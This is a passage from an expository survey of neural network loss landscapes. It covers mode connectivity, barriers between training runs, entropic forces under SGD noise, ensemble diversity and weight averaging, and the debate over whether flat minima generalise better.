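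Constant movement does not bring a network to another solution, however, because even a perfectly level region can be too large for diffusion to reach any particular solution in it. Suppose that a network with a million weights diffuses 50 units from its starting point, and that another solution also lies 50 units from that point. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of that solution, so the network will typically have moved only about 0.05 units towards or away from it, and the distance between them will have grown from 50 units to about 71.

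### Copying a network partway through training

Displacement alone also cannot show whether the weights have left a basin. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues tested how early in training the weights determine which basin a run will end in:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies, and train each to the end with its own random order of the data and its own random alterations of the images.
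3. Measure the barrier in classification error, using 30 points on the straight line between the two final networks.
4. Repeat for other values of k.

With k = 0, the copies start from identical random weights and differ only in the noise. In all but the smallest network, the error on the line still rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier shrank as k grew. These are the points from which it stayed below two percentage points on test images:

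| Network | Data | No barrier from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made late in training have less time to move apart, which could produce the same trend. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning rate schedule and trained every copy for the full number of steps, regardless of k. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

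The ImageNet results are less clear if a basin means a region of low training loss. The barrier for ResNet-50 disappeared later on training images than on test images, and the barrier for Inception-v3 on training images did not disappear at any tested k.

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and measured the error along the straight line between the two copies throughout their training. Copies made at the start had a wide ridge of high error between them the whole time. Copies made after one or two epochs had no ridge between them at first, but a lower one appeared within 10 to 20 epochs. Copies made after 15 epochs had only a small bump between them.

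They also estimate the barrier from the curvature at the two solutions. If d is the difference between the two weight vectors, and H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians, the rise in loss a fraction t of the way along the line is about

½ t(1 − t) dᵀ[tH₁ + (1 − t)H₂]d.

The estimate grows with the distance between the solutions and with the curvature in the direction that joins them. It was in the right range for ResNet-20, but it ignores how the curvature changes between the two solutions. For the one-neuron solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it gives a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1.

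### Runs that differ in a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made the difference between the copies much smaller. They trained both copies on the same data in the same order and altered the weights of one copy once, at a chosen step. Without that alteration, the two final networks are identical.

At the start of training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a tiny change to a single weight produced a barrier between the networks trained with and without the change. The change was much smaller than the random differences that computer hardware can introduce. Small changes made after only 0.5% of training produced much lower barriers than the same changes at the start. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

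The older view that the starting point largely determines the outcome holds for these networks only if the starting weights and every later rounding error are identical. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made the runs less sensitive, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by changes to the initial weights. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how batch size and weight decay affect sensitivity.

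Weight matching did not lower the barrier between these copies. Kwok and colleagues think the copies are unlikely to be just reordered versions of each other, although they cannot rule out an alignment that weight matching missed.

### Fine-tuning from shared weights

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network on a new task, so it starts late in a training run. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet more than once on each of several image collections. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some blends of their weights were slightly more accurate than either network. Two networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even if they started from the same weights.

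The fine-tuned networks were also closer together:

| Images | Distance between two fine-tuned networks | Distance between two networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Distance alone cannot explain the barrier. On chest X-rays, the networks trained from random weights had a barrier between them even though they were only 28% farther apart than the fine-tuned ones.

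Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex set on which the loss is nearly constant, with higher loss just outside it. This is stricter than requiring only the absence of a barrier. They found the edges of the basin by extending the line between two fine-tuned networks past both ends. For the photographs, clip art and drawings, each pair lay in a single basin by this definition, and the test error within it differed from its mean by at most about half a percentage point on average.

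Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that fine-tuning a pretrained language model may lead to a small set of basins instead of a single one. When they used weight matching to align the neurons within each attention head, the neurons stayed in their original order, so differences in neuron order probably do not explain the barriers between basins.

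According to Kwok and colleagues, longer pretraining does not reliably help, although it did for a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned two copies from the last pretraining checkpoint, after altering one by either 0.001% or 1% of the size of the initial weights. In both cases the final networks were about 40 units apart with no measurable barrier between them, so two runs can move far apart inside one basin.

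The trend was different for MultiBERT, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. On two of five language tasks, fine-tuning from the final checkpoint, after 2 million steps, produced higher barriers than fine-tuning from checkpoints after 20,000 or 200,000 steps. The final checkpoint still gave the most accurate fine-tuned networks, which reached 91% accuracy on one of the two tasks, compared with 84% from the earliest checkpoint. OLMo-1B, a larger language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

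### How noise creates a force along a level valley

The barriers in all these experiments lie on straight lines, and curved low-loss paths can go around them. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab propose a reason why training does not drift along such a path to another solution. Even if the loss is the same all along a valley, noise pushes the weights towards the wider parts of it.

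Their example is a valley with a level floor:

V(x, y) = ½ g(y)x².

Here y is the position along the floor, x is the distance to the side of it, and g(y) is the curvature across the valley. Gradient descent on V also receives random kicks, which on their own would make the variance of each coordinate grow by 2T per unit of time. T is the noise temperature. For SGD, it is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The force along the valley arises as follows:

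1. At a given y, the walls pull x back towards zero with strength g(y)x, while the noise drives it away. The two effects balance when the variance of x is T/g(y), so the point strays less where the walls are steep.
2. Exactly on the floor, the loss has no slope along the valley. To the side of the floor, it exerts a force of −½g′(y)x² along the valley, which points towards lower curvature.
3. If x fluctuates much faster than y drifts, x² can be replaced by its average, T/g(y). The average force along the valley is then −½T g′(y)/g(y).

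This is the force that would come from an effective potential of

V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y).

The paper prints T ln g(y) because it omits the factor of ½ from the force, but this does not affect the argument. In the long run, the point spends time on each stretch of the valley in proportion to exp(−V_eff/T), or 1/√g(y), which is proportional to the valley's typical width there. Physicists call such a force entropic because it comes from the amount of room available, and it disappears when T is zero.

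The one-neuron toy network has such a valley along the curve ab = 1. With one training example it has no minibatch noise, so suppose random noise of temperature T acts on both weights. The curvature across the valley is the sharp eigenvalue, 2(a² + 1/a²), which is lowest at a = 1. The noise therefore pushes the weights towards (1, 1) from both sides. The effective potential is about 2T higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so the weights spend about seven times as much time in a short stretch of the valley around (1, 1) as in a stretch of equal length around (10, 0.1). This push weakens as a grows, roughly as T/a, and is too weak to keep the weights near (1, 1) permanently.

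A real network has many sharp directions, and their contributions to the effective potential add up. If the curvature in each of 1,000 directions is 1% higher in the middle of a path than at its ends, the effective potential is about 5T higher there. The network would spend about 1/145 as much time on a stretch in the middle as on an equally long stretch near an end.

### Drift along paths between trained networks

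To test this, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several Wide ResNet-16-4 networks on CIFAR-10 and joined them by paths found with the elastic-band method. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature, measured by both the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues, rose steeply towards the middle. On one path they also estimated the leading part of the spectrum, and all of it shifted upwards.

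The rise in curvature along the path could simply be a result of falling loss, since sharpness can increase as the loss falls. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the loss drops only between the first two pivots (the points that define the path) and then stays about constant while the curvature keeps rising. The rise could also be a result of limited training. The search trained the pivots for about 25 epochs, compared with 200 for the networks at the ends of the path, so a longer search might have found a flatter path.

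They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a modified SGD that moved the weights to the nearest point on the path after every 15 ordinary steps. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect, because the walls can push the weights along the path only after noise has carried them off it.

The networks drifted back to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from it took longer. Close to the end, they kept drifting even though their loss rose slightly. The drift was faster with smaller batches. It was also faster with higher learning rates, even after adjusting for the larger steps. Both results would be expected if the force grows with T. Adam and SGD with momentum produced faster drift than plain SGD.

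The experiment is good evidence for a force along the path, but it does not show where unrestricted training would go. Without the step that returned them to the path, the networks wandered off it in other directions. This fits the diffusion that Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured. A network can diffuse along many flat directions while noise pushes it back from the few that lead to another known solution.

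Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the branching experiment using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and measured both loss and curvature on the straight line between the copies. For each quantity, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. This ratio was larger for the loss when the copies separated early, and larger for the curvature when they separated later. The curvature still rose between the copies after the loss barrier had nearly disappeared. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 gave similar results. The researchers infer that loss barriers matter most early in training and entropic barriers matter more later.

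However, the two ratios do not directly compare the strengths of the forces, because the entropic force is proportional to T and the force from the loss does not depend on it. The same bump in curvature therefore matters less as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

Noise can also influence which side of a loss barrier a network ends up on. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calculates the average time to cross a barrier between a flat valley and a sharp one when the noise is small compared with the barrier. SGD's noise makes the network spend a larger share of its time in the flat valley than noise of uniform strength would.

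An entropic barrier makes a crossing unlikely but not impossible, and it applies to one path at a time. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that many low-loss paths can join two solutions and that their search method may favour certain kinds. They found similar bumps in curvature on elastic-band paths and straight lines, which have different biases, but neither is a fair sample of all the paths.

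In the two-neuron toy network, the entropic barriers between two solutions depend on the path. On the five-step path from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0), the sharp eigenvalue is 4 at both ends but rises to 6 at several points in between, which creates entropic barriers. On the smooth arc (cos φ, cos φ, sin φ, sin φ), which joins the same two solutions, the eigenvalue is 4 everywhere, so there are no entropic barriers and noise could carry the weights from one solution to the other.

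## Whether different regions compute different functions, and what follows for ensembles

Separate training runs usually end at solutions with loss barriers on the straight lines between them. A barrier does not show that two solutions compute different functions, because one can exist even between two copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units and produce identical outputs for every input. Whether the functions differ matters for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks by averaging or voting, because an ensemble gains only if its members make different mistakes.

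### Why members must differ

Suppose three classifiers each misclassify 10 of 100 images, and an ensemble takes their majority vote. If all three misclassify the same 10 images, the vote is wrong on those 10 too. If no two classifiers misclassify the same image, the vote is always right. If exactly two classifiers are wrong on every misclassified image, the vote makes 15 errors, more than any single classifier.

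Most ensembles of neural networks average probabilities instead. A common measure of their quality is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, for which lower is better. With two classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 scores 0.02, and one that gives it 0.5 scores 0.5. Suppose network A gives the correct class 0.9 on one image and 0.5 on another, and network B does the reverse. Each scores 0.26 on average. Their ensemble gives 0.7 on both images and scores 0.18. If B instead gave the same probabilities as A, the ensemble would also score 0.26.

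Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, state the general rule that an ensemble's Brier score equals the average score of its members minus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. In the example, the variance is 0.08 on each image. An ensemble therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, though it can score worse than the best one.

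Averaging weights offers no such guarantee. The one-neuron toy solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return their input unchanged, and so does the average of their predictions. The average of their weights is (0, 0), which always outputs 0. For networks whose weights are close, the two kinds of average nearly agree. Each network's output differs from the mean-weight network's output by an amount roughly proportional to its displacement from the mean, and these displacements cancel, so only second-order terms remain. For example, (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) turn an input of 1 into 1.21 and 0.81, which average 1.01, and the network with the mean weights outputs 1. Weight averaging is attractive because it produces a single network, whereas an ensemble of k networks needs k times as much computation per prediction.

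### Independent runs and samples around one solution

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured how much trained networks differ in classifying the same images. Their main measure was disagreement, the fraction of test images to which two networks assign different classes. When comparing methods, they divided disagreement by the error rate, because less accurate networks disagree with others more often simply because they make more errors.

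Three convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10 reached test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Copies saved at different stages of a single run made similar predictions. The final networks from separate runs of the same architecture had almost perpendicular weight vectors, and the predictions of every pair differed to about the same extent.

They then tried four ways of sampling more networks around a finished solution:

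- **Random directions.** Move various distances from the solution along randomly chosen lines.
- **Dropout.** Switch off randomly chosen neurons.
- **Independent Gaussian noise.** Draw each weight from a normal distribution with the mean and spread that this weight had late in training.
- **Low-rank Gaussian noise.** Spread the samples along the main directions in which the weights moved late in training.

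The samples could lie far from the solution in parameter space, but their predictions stayed close to the solution's. Independent runs gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than any of the four methods, and the advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

Fort and colleagues worked out how much two networks would disagree in two idealised cases. If two ten-class networks are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 19% of images. If one network is instead a randomly perturbed copy of the other, they disagree on only 11% even when the copy's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. Independently trained networks disagreed less than in the first case, so they share some of their errors.

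The difference between methods was also large for images unlike any in the training data. Fort and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge:

| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
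| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Stages of one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian noise | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian noise | 0.034 |

They compared ensembles of different numbers of independent runs, with and without ten extra samples around each solution. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, which also reflects calibration, or how well a network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Sampling around each solution and adding independent runs had complementary benefits, but adding independent runs helped more. The pattern was the same on images corrupted by blur, noise and similar effects.

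Under the variance rule, each added member helps less than the one before. If an infinitely large ensemble of independent runs would improve the Brier score by V on average, an ensemble of M runs improves it by V(1 − 1/M). Two members give half the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes five members as common in practice, with diminishing returns beyond that.

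Fort and colleagues also separated the effects of two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Both made the final networks disagree, but the starting weights had a larger effect. With both fixed, runs on one type of processor still produced slightly different predictions, as one would expect from Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny changes early in training grow.

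### Disagreement along a low-loss path

Independent runs can disagree in their predictions even when a low-loss path connects them. Fort and colleagues used Fort and Jastrzebski's method to join two of the 71%-accurate networks by such a path. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along it, but the predictions changed, and the networks at the two ends remained distinct functions.

A network's predictions can change along the path while its test accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on how many images are misclassified. A network that misclassifies 29% of the test images can start to get some of them right as it moves along the path, while misclassifying an equal number that it previously got right. The training loss constrains the network only on the training examples, so much of its behaviour on new inputs can vary.

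The word "mode" has two meanings in this literature, which can cause confusion. Fort and colleagues use it for a distinct function, so two solutions that compute the same function count as one mode. In "mode connectivity", it refers to a solution. Independent runs can therefore find different modes in Fort and colleagues' sense even when a low-loss path connects their solutions.

### Text classifiers that follow different rules

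Disagreement on individual images reveals little about what the networks have learned. Text offers a clearer test because researchers can write sentences on which two simple rules give opposite answers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues examined copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer.

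A classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another can do well on ordinary test pairs by checking whether the two sentences share many words. This rule fails for "The lawyer visited the doctor" and "The doctor visited the lawyer", which contain the same words but do not imply each other. The HANS diagnostic set consists of sentence pairs for which such rules fail. Some of the classifiers did well on its word-overlap pairs and others did badly.

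The loss on ordinary sentences had no barrier along the straight line between two classifiers that both did well or both did badly, but there tended to be a barrier between one that did well and one that did badly. To sort all the classifiers into groups, the researchers computed each pair's convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the line between them. They found two clusters. Classifiers in the larger one were sensitive to sentence structure, though they still relied on shortcuts based on it, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

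Cluster membership predicted performance on HANS far better than the solution's sharpness did. The clusters also performed differently on ordinary sentences. Classifiers trained on a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, also formed clusters that predicted performance on sentences with reordered words. With further training on this second task, some classifiers near the edge of the smaller cluster moved towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it.

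Networks within a cluster also differed from one another. Halfway between two word-overlap classifiers, the loss on HANS was much lower than at either end, so their basin contained networks with lower loss on HANS than those SGD had found. Accuracy did not always improve along with the loss. If an ensemble's runs all came from one cluster, they would probably share a systematic error, which averaging cannot remove.

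### Cheaper ways to collect members

An ensemble of independent runs needs a full training run for each member. Cheaper methods economise by choosing members that lie closer together or that share most of their training:

| Method | Where the members lie | Training | Networks per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | At unrelated solutions, with barriers on straight lines | k runs | k |
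| Snapshot ensemble | At points along one run, mostly with barriers between them | 1 run | k |
| Fast geometric ensemble | Close together along one run | About 1 run | k |
| Simplex ensemble | On one low-loss surface | Several runs, plus the surface | k |
| Stochastic weight averaging | Close together in one basin | About 1 run | 1 |
| Model soup | Around one pretrained network | Several fine-tuning runs | 1 |

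Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divided one training run into M cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which knocks the network out of its current low point, and then lowers the rate almost to zero along a cosine curve. At the end of each cycle they saved the weights, and at test time they averaged the predictions of the saved networks. They compared this with two variants that took the same total training time. One kept the usual learning rate schedule and saved networks at equal intervals. The other restarted from new random weights in every cycle, giving a small ensemble of short independent runs. These are the test errors on CIFAR-100:

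| Network | Single network | Snapshots, usual schedule | Short independent runs | Snapshot ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 28.02% | 26.97% | 24.54% | 24.19% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 23.55% | 22.81% | 21.38% | 21.56% |
| DenseNet-40 | 24.42% | 24.63% | 22.51% | 21.93% |
| DenseNet-100 | 19.25% | 19.30% | 18.38% | 17.41% |

Ensembles of short independent runs achieve much of the same gain, and the snapshots' advantage is clearest for the largest network, which trains poorly from scratch in a few epochs. With more training time, the independent runs eventually do better. On ImageNet the gain was small. Two snapshots lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three lowered it only to 23.96%, probably because the cycles had become too short.

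The geometry fits these results. On straight lines from the last snapshot to the earlier ones, the test error mostly rose to a peak in between, so the high learning rate had carried the network over barriers. With the usual schedule, the last snapshots lay in the same low region and made highly correlated predictions. A snapshot ensemble of DenseNet-40 networks performed about as well as two fully trained independent networks, in the training time of one. Fort and colleagues later tested a related method, which also restarts the learning rate in cycles, and found its members significantly less diverse than independent runs. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) also describes late snapshots as highly correlated, and lists an accuracy of 82.1% on CIFAR-100 for five snapshots of a Wide ResNet. Another low-compute method, which builds its members by deleting weights from one network and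 retraining briefly, reached 82.7%. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that snapshots save only training time, because memory and test-time computation still grow in proportion to the number of members.

Garipov and colleagues' fast geometric ensembling uses much shorter cycles. They had found low-loss paths between solutions, which suggested that training could get from one good network to another with different predictions without moving far or crossing a barrier. Benton and colleagues instead drew ensemble members from the low-loss simplexes they had built between solutions.

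Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, replaced the fast geometric ensemble with a single network. Their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), works as follows:

1. Train the network normally for all or most of the usual time.
2. Continue with a learning rate that is constant and fairly high, or that falls repeatedly in short cycles.
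3. Save the weights after every epoch or at the end of every cycle, and keep a running average of them.
4. If the network uses batch normalisation, pass the training data through the averaged network once to recompute the stored averages.

SWA uses around 10% more memory and negligible extra computation. It improved the accuracy of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points with ten additional epochs. Across three kinds of network, the gain was over 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and over 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

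Izmailov and colleagues explain the gain by the position of SGD's weights. With a steady learning rate, noise keeps the weights moving around the edge of a set of good solutions without reaching the middle. This is expected in many dimensions, where normally distributed samples lie in a thin shell. If the shell has radius r, the average of k independent samples lies only about r/√k from its centre. In a bowl-shaped region, averaging ten such samples therefore removes nine tenths of the excess loss. Lowering the learning rate also brings the weights closer to the centre, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that averaging may substitute for lowering it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the SWA network often had a slightly higher training loss than a network trained by SGD with a falling learning rate, but a lower test error.

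Model soups average the weights of several networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network. Such networks often lie in one basin, as Neyshabur and colleagues found for images. According to Juneja and colleagues, soups work well for image classifiers but less well for text classifiers. They suggest that the average of text classifiers from different clusters may land on a loss barrier. Independently trained networks need to be aligned before their weights are averaged. Crisostomi (2026) aligns several such networks to a common arrangement of neurons, without choosing any one as the reference, and then averages them.

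### Weight averaging within and between wedges

SWA works only if the saved networks stay close enough together, and Fort and Jastrzebski used their wedge model to predict when it would fail. In the five-dimensional toy landscape, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1, 0, 0) lie on the same wedge, and so does their average, but the midpoint between solutions on different wedges generally has a high loss. If the learning rate is high enough to move the network to a different wedge between saves, the averaged network should therefore have a high loss.

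Fort and Jastrzebski trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a cyclical learning rate and varied its maximum. Averaging the weights of snapshots from training worked well when the maximum was low, but when it was high, the averaged network performed worse than a single snapshot. Averaging the snapshots' predictions avoids this problem. Fort and Jastrzebski conclude that a high maximum can even help such an ensemble by making its members more diverse, so the two methods work best with different learning rates.

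The experiment confirms a prediction of the wedge model. Like the model's other successes, though, it is little evidence for wedges over other shapes that have barriers along straight lines. Huang and colleagues' snapshots also had such barriers between them, so averaging their weights would probably have failed.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles outperform their members but question whether the diversity of independent runs provides anything a larger single network could not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

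Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles on unfamiliar images. Members disagree more on these images, and Fort and colleagues had thought this was why ensembles handle them better. But each member is also less certain of its own answer. An ensemble's total uncertainty is its members' average uncertainty plus the variance between them. For the two toy networks that gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average uncertainty is 0.34 by one standard measure, and the variance of 0.08 brings the total to 0.42. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for both.

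They also plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary test data for hundreds of networks and ensembles. An ensemble was about as accurate on shifted images as a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images, even when the ensemble's members had different architectures.

These results weaken the claim that ensembles have a special kind of robustness, but they do not contradict the finding that independent runs compute different functions. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that matching an ensemble's performance with a single network is not always straightforward, whereas adding members to an ensemble reliably improves its performance.

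A larger network compares less well with an ensemble on a different test. Yunis (2026) froze trained image networks and fitted a linear classifier to their internal features on data unlike the training set. Features from an ensemble of ordinary, independently initialised networks worked much better than those from a single larger network, even though the larger network had more parameters. Zhang and Bottou (2023) had found the same. Abe and colleagues instead tested each network's own predictions, so a larger network may match an ensemble's predictions without learning equally varied features.

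Yunis also tried to make ensemble members differ more by penalising similarity between their internal representations. In the image experiments, the resulting ensembles did better than ordinary ones. In language modelling, neither this penalty nor several other ways of encouraging diversity produced ensembles that predicted unfamiliar text better than ordinary independent runs.

### Different functions within one basin

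Ensembles can still benefit from combining independent runs even if the relabelling conjecture is true and reordering the neurons places nearly all SGD solutions in one basin. Reordering neurons never changes a network's predictions, so two runs that disagree on 15% of images before alignment still disagree on 15% afterwards. The shared basin would therefore contain the different functions that independent runs find.

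A linear model shows that solutions in one basin can compute different functions. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train the model on a single example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 1. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, as does every point on the straight line between them, so they are in one basin. But for the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Both fit the training data because the two inputs are equal there, much as word overlap and sentence structure usually agree in ordinary text. The barrier between the two clusters of text classifiers therefore does not follow just from their using different rules.

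Experiments first published in 2022 provide evidence of such variety in real basins. Yunis and colleagues repeated Frankle and colleagues' branching experiment with more than two copies. If the copies separated late enough, randomly weighted averages of their final weights had a lower training loss than the final networks. The region had many dimensions. With more than 300 copies of LeNet, a small network, every new copy still added a dimension.

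The copies nevertheless classified different training examples correctly. When they did not fit the training data perfectly, the share of examples that all of them got right was well below their average accuracy, and it was lower still when copies from several such regions were included. These figures exaggerate the differences between any two networks, because the share that all networks get right shrinks as more networks are added. Ten networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would all be right on only 35% of examples, although any two would both be right on 81%. The comparison between regions has the same problem, since it involves more networks. The experiment still shows that networks can make different predictions even when no barrier separates them.

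Fort and colleagues' samples around one solution were very similar, but this may reflect their sampling methods as much as the basin. The methods explored only random directions or directions in which the weights had recently moved. Random directions rarely lead towards another solution, so such samples can miss most of the functions in a large basin.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still attributes the success of ensembles to their members being in different basins separated by high-loss barriers. The measured disagreement between members supports the practical advice to use independent runs, but barriers explain that disagreement poorly. Two networks with a barrier between them can compute the same function, and a low-loss path, even a straight one, can connect networks that compute different functions.

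Viewing ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference calls for similar caution. Bayesian inference averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their probability given the data. If many different functions share a basin, a few training runs may not represent them in the right proportions. Abe and colleagues warn against treating ensemble members as true samples from the distribution of weights given the data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, but with a prior, the distribution assumed before training, that is learned from the data. Even if so, the average need not be exact for a prior chosen in advance.

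## Whether the size of a basin explains generalisation

Networks that fit the same training data equally well can differ greatly on new data. Two claims connect this difference with the size of the low-loss region around a solution, its basin in the loose sense. The flatness claim is that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. The volume hypothesis is that training usually finds solutions that generalise because such solutions fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space, so almost any method of reaching a low loss would find one. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, flat solutions might generalise best but be so rare that only a particular optimiser finds them.

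A region that is 1% wider than another in each of a million directions has about 10⁴³²¹ times its volume, because the differences multiply. If the regions that generalise were even slightly wider than the rest, a random low-loss network would almost certainly come from one of them, unless the narrower regions were more numerous by a similar factor. This happens in the binary perceptron, where isolated solutions vastly outnumber those in the dense clusters.

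### Arguments for flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat solution takes less information to describe. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights over which the error stays roughly constant, so a rough value for each weight is enough. Specifying a weight takes three bits if it can lie anywhere in an eighth of its permitted range, but ten bits if it must lie within 1/1,024 of that range. Among models that fit equally well, one with a shorter description can store fewer accidental details of the training data, so it should overfit less.

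Another argument assumes that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the training loss is ½λw² and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1, the test loss at the training minimum is 0.005 when λ is 1 and 0.5 when λ is 100. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe this as the intuitive appeal of flatness. However, real test losses need not be shifted copies of the training loss.

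In influential experiments, Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained with large batches tended to generalise worse and to reach sharper minima. They measured sharpness as the largest increase in loss within a small distance of the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution. The correlation fits the flatness claim, but batch size could affect sharpness and generalisation separately.

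Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) gives somewhat stronger evidence because it changes sharpness deliberately. At each step, it lowers the highest loss near the current weights instead of the loss at those weights, and it often improves generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reproduces the theorem behind SAM, which bounds the test loss by the highest training loss within a distance ρ plus an extra term. With a million weights, 50,000 examples and a ρ as large as the length of the weight vector, the extra term is about 3.7, and it grows as ρ shrinks. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a network of this size.

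### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that sharpness depends on how the weights represent a function. In the one-neuron toy network, moving along the valley ab = 1 from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies the sharp eigenvalue by about 50 without changing the function. Keskar and colleagues' measure has the same problem, since the loss within a distance of 0.1 reaches 0.021 around (1, 1) and 1.0 around (10, 0.1).

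ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between layers. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes.

Measuring the volume of the low-loss region does not help, because that volume is infinite around every minimum in such a network, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. The toy network shows why:

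1. Draw a square around (1, 1) in which both weights run from 0.9 to 1.1. Its area is 0.04, and the loss inside it is at most 0.044.
2. Double a and halve b at every point of the square. The result is a rectangle with a between 1.8 and 2.2 and b between 0.45 and 0.55. Its area is again 0.04, and the losses inside it are the same as before.
3. Repeat this without end. The rectangles never overlap, and all of them belong to the connected region where the loss is at most 0.044, so the region's area is infinite.

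Depth also affects sharpness. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives a lower bound on a solution's sharpness, and this bound grows in proportion to depth. If the toy network is a chain of L weights whose product must be 1, its flattest solution sets every weight to 1 and has a sharpness (largest Hessian eigenvalue) of 2L. A chain of ten weights therefore has a sharpness of at least 20, while a chain of two that computes the same function can have a sharpness as low as 4.

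Dinh and colleagues showed that a solution need not be flat to generalise. They did not show that training reaches the artificially sharp copies, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 cannot settle at (10, 0.1). Sharpness could still help predict which of the solutions that training reaches will generalise.

### Measures that survive rescaling

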